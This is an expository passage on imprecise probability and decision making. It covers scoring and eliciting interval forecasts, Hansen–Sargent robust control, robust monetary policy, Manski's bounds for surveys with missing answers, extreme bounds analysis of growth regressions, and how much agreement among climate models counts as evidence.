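The problem is that, among intervals centred on 0.5, the score gives the lowest penalty to the same one whatever the evidence. That interval has a width of 2α − 1, so with α at 0.75 it runs from 0.25 to 0.75, even for an agent who knows that the coin is fair. Carr similarly objects that on Konek's view the right amount of imprecision depends on what the agent values rather than on how much her evidence tells her about the chances. Berger and Das add that if imprecise opinions can dominate precise ones that obey the rules of probability, Joyce's argument for those rules no longer works.

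*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) develops the approach for sets of desirable gambles. An agent can err by counting a gamble as desirable when it isn't, or by failing to count one that is. A large credal set leads to fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second, and Konek's scores average the two. The aim is to show that for every coherent set of gambles, there is some score on which no other set dominates it. Even if this succeeds, the agent still needs a reason to use a score that favours her own set, and that reason has to come from how much she minds each kind of error.

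### Measuring accuracy against chances

Carr proposes that a probability is accurate if it is close to the objective chance, whatever the outcome. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Carr measures a credal set's inaccuracy in two ways, first by the member nearest to the chance and then by the member furthest from it. An agent should first rule out any set that another dominates on the first measure, which leaves only sets containing all three possible chances. Among these, she should rule out any that another dominates on the second measure, which leaves only sets that stay between 0.2 and 0.8. The remaining sets have the imprecision that her evidence seems to warrant.

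The result depends on the order of the two steps. If the agent applied the second measure first, she would choose a precise forecast of 0.5, because it is never more than 0.3 from the chance, while the furthest member of the set can be 0.6 away. Carr accepts that other equally plausible choices would give different results, and doubts that rationality ever requires imprecision. An agent who uses the nearest member first is already being cautious, because she treats leaving out the right chance as worse than including wrong ones.

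The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein instead questions whether an imprecise opinion is a definite state with a score of its own. If imprecision means it is indeterminate which precise opinion the agent has, there is no separate imprecise opinion for a precise one to match. Schoenfield also thinks this possibility is worth exploring. Levinstein suggests that an agent who cares only about truth could be in this position because she hasn't settled how to weigh the value of being right against the risk of being wrong. This can explain why she is imprecise about an unfamiliar coin but not about one she knows is fair, if every way of weighing value against risk supports a probability of 0.5 for the fair coin. But the explanation depends on her unsettled values as well as her evidence.

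### Getting honest reports of an interval

Forecasters usually inform other people's decisions, so it also matters whether rewarding them with a scoring rule can get them to report their intervals honestly. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, first consider rules under which an honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other report on every model in the forecaster's credal set. They prove that only a constant scoring rule does this. Under such a rule, a forecaster whose only model is p must not expect to gain by claiming complete ignorance, and one whose set contains every model must not expect to gain, on model p, by announcing p. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score on p, so the first forecaster gains nothing by being precise.

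Singh and colleagues solve this by involving the person who will use the forecast. She pays the forecaster a share of her gains and explains in advance how she will average the models. If she always gave both ends of the interval equal weight, reporting 0.4 to 0.7 would have the same effect as reporting exactly 0.55. She therefore announces only how likely each set of weights is, and picks the weights at random after she receives the report. The forecaster then does best only by reporting the interval honestly, provided that even a small change in probability would change the user's best decision.

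The scheme still relies on the forecaster averaging her own models with the same random weights. Suppose she follows Gamma-maximin instead, her payment depends on the Brier score, and all weights are equally likely. Her worst expected penalty is then 0.27 if she honestly reports 0.4 to 0.7, but only 0.25 if she reports 0.5. So the method works for forecasters willing to average their models, but many people keep a credal set because they are unwilling to do that.

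Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, also tie scores to a particular decision, but their decision-maker considers the worst case. Singh and colleagues note that no report scores better than an honest one under the resulting rule, but other reports may score equally well.

One can also test forecasts by checking whether events happen as often as predicted. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), interval forecasts pass if the number of events is between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.4 to 0.7 on each of a hundred days passes if it rains on 40 to 70 of them. But a forecaster who gives 0 to 1 every day always passes, so this test gives forecasters no reason to make informative forecasts.

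### The kind of caution an agent needs

A general taste for caution does not justify imprecision either. An agent who wants to minimize her worst-case Brier penalty should forecast exactly 0.5 for a coin, because any other precise forecast risks a penalty above 0.25. Pettigrew uses extreme caution of this kind to argue for giving all possibilities equal probability. *Learning is a Risky Business* objects that this would prevent people from learning from experience. For example, an agent who considers every sequence of ten tosses equally likely must still give heads a probability of 0.5 on the tenth toss after seeing nine heads.

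To defend a credal set, an agent needs to hold one of two views. The first is a form of caution, on which leaving out the right model is worse than including wrong ones. The second is that her opinions should be no more precise than her evidence, whether or not this makes them more accurate. Either view gives her a reason to withhold a precise probability, but neither follows from the aim of accuracy alone, so a Bayesian who cares only about being close to the truth can reasonably reject both.

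## Robust control against models close to a baseline

An agent often has one model that she mostly trusts. A central bank's economists, for example, may have a model of the economy that they think is roughly right but know is not exactly right. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a way for a policymaker to use such a baseline model while guarding against its errors. She plans as if an opponent will see her policy and then replace the baseline with whichever nearby model makes that policy do worst. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a zero-sum game and relates it to Gamma-maximin.

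Robust control comes from engineering. In the 1970s, engineers could design the best possible controller for a given model of a machine, but a small error in the model could make the controller fail. In lecture slides on robustness, Williams cites an influential 1978 paper by Doyle about LQG, the standard design of the time. The abstract of "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators" reads "There are none", meaning that LQG guarantees no margin for such errors.

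### Two ways to limit the opponent

Hansen and Sargent measure how far a model p is from the baseline q by relative entropy:

R(p, q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s)), summing over all states s,

where log is the natural logarithm. This is 0 if the two models are the same, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart from data. If the baseline is a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 is at a distance of 0.02, and one that makes heads certain is at 0.69. A model that gives some probability to an event the baseline rules out is infinitely far away. The opponent can therefore make a feared event likelier but cannot introduce a new one.

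QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture from an open-source economics project, sets out two versions of the method. In the constraint form, the opponent may pick any model within a fixed distance η of the baseline. This is Gamma-maximin with a credal set that surrounds the baseline like a ball. In the penalty form, the opponent may pick any model but pays a price θ for each unit of distance. An option with payoffs u is then worth

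min over all p of { Eₚ[u] + θ × R(p, q) } = −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)].

A lower θ makes it cheaper to leave the baseline, so it represents more fear that the baseline is wrong.

Suppose the baseline gives two states a probability of 0.5 each, and a gamble pays 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. If the opponent gives the bad state probability b, the expected payoff is 1 − b. Raising b lowers this payoff at a rate of 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of θ log(b/(1 − b)). The opponent chooses the b at which the two rates are equal, so the odds of the bad state are exp(1/θ) to 1. When θ is 1, these odds are about 2.72 to 1 and b is about 0.73. The expected payoff is then 0.27 and the penalty is 0.11, so the gamble is worth their sum, 0.38. When θ is 10, b is only 0.525 and the gamble is worth 0.49. As θ falls towards 0, the gamble's value approaches the worst payoff, which is its value under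 Wald's rule.

If η is 0.11, the constraint form has the same worst model, but the gamble is worth only 0.27 because there is no penalty to add back. The two forms also respond differently to higher stakes. If the gamble pays 2 instead of 1, the worst model in the constraint form stays the same, so the value doubles to 0.54. In the penalty form with θ at 1, shifting probability to the bad state now does more damage for the same penalty, so the worst model raises that state's probability to 0.88, and the value rises only from 0.38 to 0.57. An agent using the penalty form therefore prefers the original gamble to a sure 0.35 but prefers a sure 0.7 to the doubled gamble. This violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence, under which doubling every payoff leaves the ranking unchanged.

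The penalty form has no sharp cutoff for which models count. A model far from the baseline affects the decision only if the loss under that model outweighs its penalty.

### Setting θ by how hard the models are to tell apart

It is hard to say by introspection whether θ should be 1 or 10. Hansen and Sargent instead ask how easily data would expose the worst-case model. Imagine a statistician who sees a sample that came from either the baseline or the worst-case model, and who picks the one that makes the sample more probable. The detection error probability is her chance of picking wrongly, averaged over the two cases. It is 50% if the models are identical and close to 0 if they are easy to tell apart. For the gamble that pays 1 or 0, with a hundred past observations of which state occurred, the figures are roughly:

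| θ | Worst-case probability of the bad state | Value of the gamble | Detection error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.49 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | below 1% |

If the hundred observations fitted the baseline, the agent has little reason to fear the model in the last row, because she would almost certainly have noticed the difference, but she might reasonably fear the one in the row above. The acceptable error rate is still a judgement, like a significance level in statistics, but it is easier to think about than θ. It also makes her caution depend on how much evidence she has, since the same error rate requires a higher θ when there are more observations.

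Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, use this method on a puzzle about share prices. American shares have earned so much more than safe assets that standard theory can explain the gap only if people are extremely averse to risk. Thomas Tallarini showed that a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 would be enough. Robert Lucas objected that nobody has found such values in people's portfolios, insurance deductibles or wages. Barillas and colleagues reply that the penalty form leads to exactly the same formula, with a coefficient of

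γ = 1 + 1/((1 − β)θ),

where β is the weight people give to the next quarter relative to this one. A high γ could therefore reflect doubt about the model rather than dislike of risk.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on that paper, reproduces the calibration for 235 quarters of US data, with β at 0.995. In the baseline, consumption grows by 0.495% a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The opponent does the most harm by lowering average growth and leaving the standard deviation unchanged. The last two columns follow from the lecture's formulas.

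| Detection error probability | γ | θ | Average growth in the worst-case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 9.1 | 0.44% |
| 10% | 34 | 6.0 | 0.41% |
| 5% | 44 | 4.7 | 0.39% |
| 1% | 62 | 3.3 | 0.34% |

In the row for 5%, people fear that consumption grows by 0.39% a quarter instead of 0.495%, and a statistician with nearly sixty years of data would confuse the two models one time in twenty. This fear accounts for almost nine-tenths of the reward for risk that share returns imply. Accounting for all of it requires a γ of about 50, which corresponds to a detection error probability of about 3%. A fear of that size is modest compared with a risk aversion of 50, although a sceptic could object that the data would usually be enough to rule out a model this far from the baseline.

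The equivalence limits the preferences this rule can express. Ranking options by −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)] is the same as ranking them by the baseline expectation of −exp(−u/θ), because the logarithm preserves order. The agent therefore chooses like a Bayesian who has a single model and a stronger dislike of risk, and an observer cannot tell the two apart from such choices. She also can't make Ellsberg's choices. If her baseline gives each colour in the urn a probability of 1/3, the bets on red and blue are worth the same to her, since they have the same two payoffs with the same probabilities. To prefer red, she would have to treat its probability as known and not let the opponent change it.

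### Decisions that unfold over time

Most policies involve a series of decisions. In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly sees which state she is in, takes an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the move depend only on her present state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, she has a set P(s, a) of possible probabilities for each state s and action a. The value of being in a state is

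V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of { r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′)V(s′) },

where r is the immediate payoff, β is the weight on the future, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. She can solve this by reasoning backwards, as in an ordinary decision process.

The equation assumes that the opponent's choice in one state does not limit its choices in others. This assumption is called rectangularity because the full set of models then contains every combination of the models allowed in each state, as a rectangle contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates.

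Rectangularity can add a lot of pessimism. Suppose a bet pays 1 if two tosses land differently, using the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. If the chance h is the same on both tosses, the bet is worth 2h(1 − h), which is at least 0.42. With rectangularity, the opponent can set the chance at 0.7 for the first toss, keep it there if the coin lands heads, and lower it to 0.4 if it lands tails. The bet is then worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.33.

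The agent may even choose a policy that is worse than an available alternative on every model she began with. Suppose a driver has to pass ten junctions and knows that exactly one is blocked, which will delay her by an hour, but doesn't know which. At each junction she can take a detour that adds twelve minutes. If she never takes a detour, she loses one hour on every model. With rectangularity, the worst case at each junction is that this is the blocked one, so she takes all ten detours and loses two hours.

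People accept rectangularity because without it the worst model can change as events unfold, so an agent may not want to carry out her own plan. The agent who paid not to learn which urn her marble would come from had this problem. Rectangularity removes the conflict by including these changes in the opponent's plan from the start. Without rectangularity, the best policy can also be very hard to compute.

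Enlarging the set to make it rectangular works badly with relative entropy. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn that this can leave the agent with a degenerate decision problem once she also fears misspecification. For example, if the opponent has a fixed budget of relative entropy for the whole future, a drastic change in one rarely reached state uses little of it, because each change is weighted by the probability of reaching that state. A rectangular set would then allow changes that drastic in all the rarely reached states at once. The penalty form avoids this because every change is penalized wherever it occurs. The agent can still reason backwards, using −θ log E_q[exp(−V/θ)] at each step in place of the ordinary expectation.

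In many models of monetary policy, losses are quadratic and the economy responds linearly. A policymaker who trusts such a model can first find the best policy as if she knew the future, and then substitute her best forecasts for the unknown values. Hansen and Sargent show in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that if she fears the model is misspecified, only the forecasts in the second step change.

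### Why a robust policy may be a stronger one

William Brainard argued in 1967 that policymakers should do less when they are more uncertain about the effect of their policy. Suppose a shock will push inflation one point above its target, and each unit of policy lowers inflation by an uncertain number of points with mean 1 and variance σ². The response that minimizes the expected squared miss is 1/(1 + σ²) units, which shrinks as σ² grows.

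In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) derives the robust response for a policymaker who knows only a range for her policy's effect. If the whole range is positive, she responds with 1 divided by its midpoint, which makes the misses at the two ends equal in size. If the effect could be zero or negative, she does nothing.

| Possible effect of one unit of policy | Robust response |
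|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 to 1.4 | 1.42 |
| −0.01 to 1.4 | 0 |

The response is milder than 1 if the main danger is that policy works too well, and stronger than 1 if the main danger is that it hardly works. It can change abruptly, as the last two rows show. With an effect between 0.01 and 1.4, a response of 1.42 misses the target by at most 0.99, while doing nothing misses it by 1. The choice between a strong policy and none therefore depends on a tiny difference in the worst case, although their results differ greatly if the effect is near 1. Barlevy sees "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in this.

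Uncertainty about how long shocks last also favours a stronger response. Suppose a fraction of each shock carries over into the next period, and the policymaker knows only that the fraction is between 0.3 and 0.9. She must fix in advance how strongly to respond to the previous shock. The robust response is about 0.71, above the midpoint of 0.6, because persistent shocks keep causing misses, which makes underestimating the fraction more harmful than overestimating it. Barlevy adds that a Bayesian who spread her probability evenly around the midpoint would also respond by more than 0.6, so the stronger policy comes from this asymmetry rather than from attention to the worst case.

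### Sims's criticism and the replies

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the economist Christopher Sims objects to using robust control to advise central banks. He accepts worst-case calculations only as a shortcut for finding a probability model that the policymaker might really believe. In his view, the policymaker should examine the beliefs that would justify the robust policy and discard the result if those beliefs make no sense.

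Worst-case models often fail this test because they depend on the option being evaluated. When θ is 1, the worst model for the two-state gamble gives the bad state a probability of 0.73. For a gamble that pays 1 in that state and 0 in the other, the worst model gives the same state a probability of 0.27. An agent can't believe both models, and her evidence supports neither of them over the baseline.

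Sims also objects that worst-case rules violate the sure-thing principle and can lead an agent to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. This objection applies to the constraint form but not to the penalty form with a single baseline, because an agent using that penalty form ranks options as some Bayesian would.

Sims also complained that researchers using robust control examine minor doubts carefully but ignore major ones. The studies he reviewed let the opponent alter the details of a model that described the economy close to its normal state. Sims thought two other questions mattered much more: whether steady inflation affects output in the long run, and whether falling prices could spiral out of a central bank's control. All three studies ignored the limit on how far interest rates could fall below zero. The rhetoric of robustness could then mislead policymakers into thinking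 they had dealt with model uncertainty.

Barlevy defends worst-case rules against Lars Svensson's complaint that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control", arguing that a policymaker who has no probabilities for the models cannot call the worst one unlikely. Barlevy also regards the sure-thing principle as a matter of taste, and cites work by Menahem Yaari showing that people who maximise expected utility are open to other kinds of exploitation.

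Sims's test also cannot always be applied. Barlevy describes a hiker who is one mile from a long straight road but has forgotten which direction it is in. If she walks a mile and then follows a circle around her starting point, she is sure to reach the road within 7.28 miles. A better path guarantees that she reaches it within 6.40 miles. No probabilities for the road's direction would make this path the shortest on average, so she has no belief to inspect, yet many people find the path sensible.

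A more direct reply is that the agent never claimed to believe the worst-case model. Hansen and colleagues, in a passage quoted in Lanzani's (2025) *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describe the opponent's malevolence as a tool for "analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules". This reply addresses the objection that her belief is senseless, but not the objection that she neglects some doubts. If the baseline is wrong about deflation, a small ball around it may contain only models that are also wrong about deflation. Enlarging the ball is not an easy remedy, because an agent who allows too many kinds of error may find little of value to say about her decision, as Hansen and Marinacci (2016) note in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*.

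### Doubting every model on the list

Some recent work starts from several models instead of one. A government planning climate policy may have a list of competing climate models and suspect that none is exactly right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate doubt about which listed model is best from doubt about whether any is correct. They call the listed models structured, because each has a scientific motivation. All other models are unstructured and serve only as a "protective belt" around the list. An option's value is

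min over q in Q of min over all p of { Eₚ[u] + θ × R(p, q) },

where Q is the list. The agent finds the option's penalty-form value with each listed model as the baseline, and then takes the lowest. If θ is infinite, she has no fear of misspecification, and the rule is Gamma-maximin on the list.

This lets an agent add major rivals to the list, which goes some way towards meeting Sims's complaint. It also changes what she can compare. Like Gilboa and colleagues, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues give the agent an incomplete ranking that she can rely on and a complete one for making choices. In the incomplete ranking, one option is at least as good as another only if its penalty-form value is at least as high for every listed model. For the coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, with θ at 1, the values are:

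| Option | Expected utility across the list | Penalty-form value across the list |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 on heads | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.29 to 0.58 |
| B: a sure 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C: 1 on tails | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.21 to 0.48 |

Under the ordinary unanimity rule, the agent prefers A to a sure 0.35 and cannot rank A against a sure 0.6. With the extra doubt, she cannot rank A against the sure 0.35, and she prefers the sure 0.6 to A. Adding models to a credal set under the unanimity rule only removes rankings, but the extra doubt also adds rankings in favour of sure payments. These added rankings are harder to defend as proofs, because if a critic points out that A is worth 0.7 on one of her own models, she can answer only that she does not fully trust that model.

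Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, treat errors in the predicted distribution of the next observation separately from errors in the prior probabilities of an unknown parameter. An agent predicting coin tosses, for example, might trust her prior probabilities for the coin's possible biases but doubt that the bias stays constant from toss to toss.

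Lanzani lets the agent's doubt depend on how well her models have fit the data. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the listed models and updates them by conditioning. She values an option by averaging its penalty-form values across the models, weighted by these probabilities, instead of taking the lowest value. After each observation, she adjusts θ by comparing the probability that her best listed model assigned to all the data so far with the probability assigned by the best-fitting model from a much wider set. The larger the average shortfall per observation, the lower her θ.

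An example of Lanzani's shows why this can help. An agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet gains 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The agent considers two models, in which the chance of heads is 0.9 and 0.4, but the true chance is 0.6. A Bayesian agent comes to favour the 0.4 model because it fits the data better. The agent therefore keeps betting on tails and loses 0.2 a round on average, while expecting to gain 0.2.

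Lanzani's agent also comes to favour that model, but she notices that it fits badly. Its average shortfall settles at about 0.08, and she sets 1/θ equal to the shortfall divided by a constant c. On the model with 0.4, a bet on tails has a negative penalty-form value once 1/θ is above about 0.41, so she ends up staying out if c is below 0.2. If the chance had been 0.4, the shortfall would have shrunk to 0 and she would have kept betting like a Bayesian.

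Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable c keeps the agent's long-run average payoff close to what she could have guaranteed, and close to the best possible if one of her models is correct. One condition is that the same listed model fits best whatever she does. The right c differs between decision problems, so the agent still has to choose it. If her doubt responds too slowly to bad predictions, she ends up acting like a Bayesian with a wrong model, and if it responds too quickly, she ends up considering the worst case over every model that hers do not strictly rule out.

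A decision maker's doubt about her model may never settle. A central bank whose model predicts well under a cautious policy will come to trust the model and try a bolder policy. If the model predicts badly under the bolder policy, the bank will return to the cautious one, and the cycle can start again. Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy.

### What a robust agent can assert

A robust agent can say a good deal about her policy. In the constraint form, she can say that its expected utility is at least a certain amount on every model within η of the baseline. The penalty form supports a graded guarantee. If V is the option's value, then for every model p,

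Eₚ[u] ≥ V − θ × R(p, q).

With θ at 1, the two-state gamble has a value of 0.38, so its expected payoff is at least 0.36 under any model within 0.02 of the baseline and at least 0.18 under any model within 0.2. The guarantee weakens steadily as models get further from the baseline.

A decision-maker who guards against models close to a baseline can assert much less about the world than if she trusted the baseline alone. Suppose she accepts a proposition only if every model within distance η of the baseline gives it a probability of at least 0.9, and the baseline gives rain a probability of 0.95. If η is 0.11, some of these models give rain a probability as low as 0.82, so she suspends judgement. She can assert that it will rain only if η is at most about 0.02. The penalty form does not exclude any model at a finite distance, so if she applied the acceptance rule to all of them, she could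 assert only what the baseline makes certain. To assert more, she needs a cutoff on distance, which she did not need for choosing an action.

A cautious decision maker uses the worst-case model to choose actions, not to make forecasts. In the calibration for American consumption, people act as if growth averaged 0.39% a quarter, but their best estimate is still 0.495%. If asked how fast consumption will grow, they should give the baseline figure and say how far they trust it. Barlevy mentions an argument by Martin Ellison and Sargent that the committee that sets American interest rates may work this way. Its members seem to disregard their staff's forecasts despite knowing they are good, which makes sense if they are guarding against the forecasts being wrong. An outsider who inferred the committee's beliefs from its interest rates would then think it was more pessimistic than it was.

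## How wide to draw the set of models

An agent who uses robust control can limit her set of models by how easily she could distinguish each one from her baseline using data. But an agent often has no baseline and must choose her models on other grounds. If she then says only what all of them agree on, that choice largely determines what she can say.

### Surveys with missing answers

The economist Charles Manski works on problems where one can see exactly what each extra assumption adds. Suppose 70% of the people in a large random sample reply to a survey, and 60% of those who reply have jobs. Respondents with jobs then make up 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the sample. The survey contains no information about the 30% who did not reply. If none of them has a job, the employed share is 42%, and if all of them do, it is 72%. In general, if a share r of the sample replies and a share e of the respondents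 have jobs, then

r × e ≤ employed share ≤ r × e + (1 − r).

Manski derives this range in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) as a special case of a result about averages. Economists call an answer partially identified when data narrow it to a range but not to a point. The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of people who did not reply, so a larger sample would not shrink it.

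The statistician's credal set here contains one model for each possible employment rate x among the people who did not reply. The overall employment rate is 0.42 + 0.3x, which is above one half only if x is above about 0.27. She therefore cannot say that most people have jobs without a further assumption.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Employed share | "Most have jobs" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% to 72% | Cannot say |
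| At least half as likely as respondents to have jobs | 51% to 72% | Can say |
| Exactly as likely as respondents to have jobs | 60% | Can say |

The last row uses the simplest version of the usual assumption. Manski (2016) points out in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* that government agencies commonly publish a single figure. They account for missing answers with weights and imputed answers that treat non-response as random among otherwise similar people. The survey data cannot refute this assumption, because they contain no answers from the people it is about.

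Manski's law of decreasing credibility is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". This is close to a truism, since a conclusion that needs fewer assumptions has fewer ways to go wrong. More usefully, he advises researchers to report first what the data show without any assumptions, which people with different views can all accept, and then how much each assumption narrows the range of possible conclusions. Here, this shows that the usual assumption is much stronger than the claim about most people requires.

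Some assumptions are also much safer than others. Suppose the statistician contacted half of the sample by telephone and half by letter, choosing at random. In the telephone group 80% replied, and 56% of the whole group said they had jobs, so the employed share is between 56% and 76%. In the letter group 60% replied, and 28% of the whole group said they had jobs, so the share is between 28% and 68%. Combined, the groups give the same figures as before, with 70% replying and 42% reporting a job. But because she split the sample at random, the true share should be the same in both groups, apart from sampling error, and so must lie between 56% and 68%. She can therefore say that most people have jobs without assuming anything about why some did not reply. Unlike the usual assumption, this one can be tested, because she would have known that the groups differed if the two ranges had not overlapped.

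### Results that survive every regression

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one variable when certain others stay fixed, and the estimate can depend heavily on which others the researcher includes. As a strict remedy, Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, proposed extreme bounds analysis. It applies the unanimity rule to regressions instead of probability models, accepting a result only if it holds for every choice of the optional variables.

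Research on economic growth became the best-known test case. Economists had found dozens of variables that seemed to explain why some countries grow faster than others, and theory gave little guidance about which ones belonged in the same regression. Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, tested these variables one at a time. Each regression included a few standard variables, such as a country's initial income, the variable under test, and up to three others. They ran every combination and took a margin of two standard errors on each side of every estimate. A variable failed if the lowest point of all these margins was below zero and the highest was above it, so a single regression that left the sign in doubt was enough. They found that almost all results were fragile, although countries that invested a larger share of their output reliably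 grew faster.

Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, repeated the test on 59 variables. Each regression included a country's income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960, the variable under test, and three of the other 58, which made 30,856 regressions per variable. Only one variable passed, the share of the population that is Confucian, which he considers little more than a label for the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

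Sala-i-Martin blamed the test, because anyone who runs enough regressions is almost bound to find one with the wrong sign. He replaced it with a weaker one. For each regression, he calculated the share of the estimate's probability distribution that lay on one side of zero. He then averaged these shares, giving more weight to regressions that fit the data better. A variable passed if its average was above 0.95, and 21 of the 59 did. In the table, a variable counts as significant in a regression if its estimate is more than two standard errors from zero.

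| Variable | Share of regressions in which it is significant | Extreme bounds | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian share of population | 100% | Passes | 1.000, passes |
| Years with an open economy | 99.97% | Fails | 1.000, passes |
| War | 17% | Fails | 0.984, passes |
| Revolutions and coups | 3% | Fails | 0.995, passes |
| Public investment | 1% | Fails | 0.915, fails |

The variable "years with an open economy" failed the strict test because of about ten regressions out of more than thirty thousand. When Sala-i-Martin added the investment rate to every regression, it passed. The result therefore depended on how he defined the set of regressions, which he had to do before running any of them.

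The weaker test has the opposite fault. The variable for revolutions and coups passed although it was significant in only 3% of the regressions, because a few regressions that fitted well received almost all the weight. In effect the test discards regressions that fit badly, much as an agent might discard models that predicted badly. But a good fit can be misleading, for example if growth affects a variable that is supposed to explain it. If every regression counts equally, six of the 21 variables drop below 0.95, including war and revolutions.

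In *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions* (2004), Hoover and Perez tried both tests on simulated data in which they knew which variables mattered. Levine and Renelt's test rarely accepted an irrelevant variable, but it hardly ever detected a relevant one. Sala-i-Martin's test detected the relevant variables but also accepted many irrelevant ones, and Hoover and Perez call it "undiscriminating". Because nearly every variable fails Levine and Renelt's test, failing it is little evidence that a variable doesn't matter.

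*What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* (McAleer, Pagan and Volker, 1985) had already objected that extreme bounds analysis is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace, because the researcher still has to decide which variables to include in every model and which to treat as optional.

A numerical example from Ericsson, in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, explains why agreement among regressions can be a poor guide in either direction. The figures would fit the following case. One unit of fertiliser raises a field's yield by 1, one unit of waterlogging lowers it by 3, and farmers tend to put more fertiliser on waterlogged fields, with a correlation of 0.5. A regression that includes both variables gives fertiliser its true effect of 1. A regression that leaves out waterlogging gives it an effect of about

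1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5,

because fertiliser gets the blame for the wet ground. The two regressions disagree about the sign, so the effect of fertiliser fails the test. Yet the data are not ambiguous. With a hundred fields, the full regression estimates the effect with a standard error of only about 0.12, and it also explains why the shorter one goes wrong. There is no good reason to give the shorter regression a veto.

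Now suppose nobody measured waterlogging. Every regression leaves it out, and adding or dropping irrelevant variables makes no difference, so fertiliser appears harmful in all of them and the result passes the test even though it is wrong. Ericsson concludes that having the true model in the set is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be robust in Leamer's sense.

Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, recommend starting with a single regression that contains every candidate variable and letting a program remove those that contribute little. This left them with five of 62 candidates in a data set of 138 countries, and sixteen of 41 in another of 72 countries. They argue that searching through many regressions does little harm if the true model is a special case of the starting regression, but they admit that this condition is hard to believe for economic growth.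 Their method doesn't reject a variable just because it fails in a bad regression, but the researcher still has to decide what goes into the first one.

### Agreement among climate models

Climate scientists often use a standard between unanimity and averaging. Different research centres run their own climate models, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, shows on its maps where the models agree. In the simplest maps of its 2021 report, diagonal lines cover regions where fewer than 80% of the models agree on the direction of a change, such as whether rainfall will increase or decrease.

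A more detailed version also compares the change with natural variation. It counts a signal as robust only if at least 66% of the models show a change larger than this variation and at least 80% show a change in the same direction. The extra condition matters because models that all predict almost no change in rainfall may seem to conflict if some predict a slight increase and others a slight decrease.

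Under an 80% standard, one outlying model can no longer block a claim that all the others support. However, two claims can each meet the standard even though their conjunction does not. If eight of ten models predict a wetter north and eight predict a drier south, as few as six may predict both. Someone who reads both claims off a map and plans for the combination may then be relying on a prediction that four of the models do not make. Requiring unanimity avoids this problem, just as it lets an agent combine hedged assertions.

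Unlike unanimity, the share of models that agree also depends on how many versions of each model are on the list. Suppose seven of ten models predict wetter winters, which falls short of 80%. The developers of one of the seven then add five variants with trivial changes. Now twelve of fifteen models agree, which is exactly 80%, without any new evidence about the climate.

Climate models are not independent, because research groups borrow code, use similar approximations for clouds and other processes too small to simulate directly, and check their models against the same observations. This could make their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose that each model has a 70% chance of getting the direction of a change right, and that both directions seemed equally likely beforehand. If ten independent models agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If the ten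 are instead two independent groups of five, and the models within each group always give the same answer, the odds are only (0.7/0.3)², or about 5 to 1.

Real climate models are somewhere between these extremes. They share some well-established physics, which is a good reason to trust them whether or not they agree. But if they all leave out the same process, they may all be wrong together, like the regressions that left out waterlogging. So agreement is better evidence when the models differ in the assumptions most likely to be mistaken. The range of their predictions is also a doubtful guide to how wide a credal set should be, since research groups try to build the best models they can, not to cover everything that might happen.

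### Wider sets for higher stakes

All these methods produce one set of models for every purpose. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, proposes that an agent keep several nested credal sets. If a claim holds on every model in a small set, she believes it with limited confidence, and with more if it also holds throughout a larger set. Hill compares the sets to a scientific community, with leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. The community holds a view more confidently the further out the agreement extends.

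Manski's three ranges for employment can form such a family. The smallest set contains only the model with 60% employed, the next covers 51% to 72%, and the largest covers 42% to 72%. "Most have jobs" is true in every model in the middle set, but not in every model in the largest.

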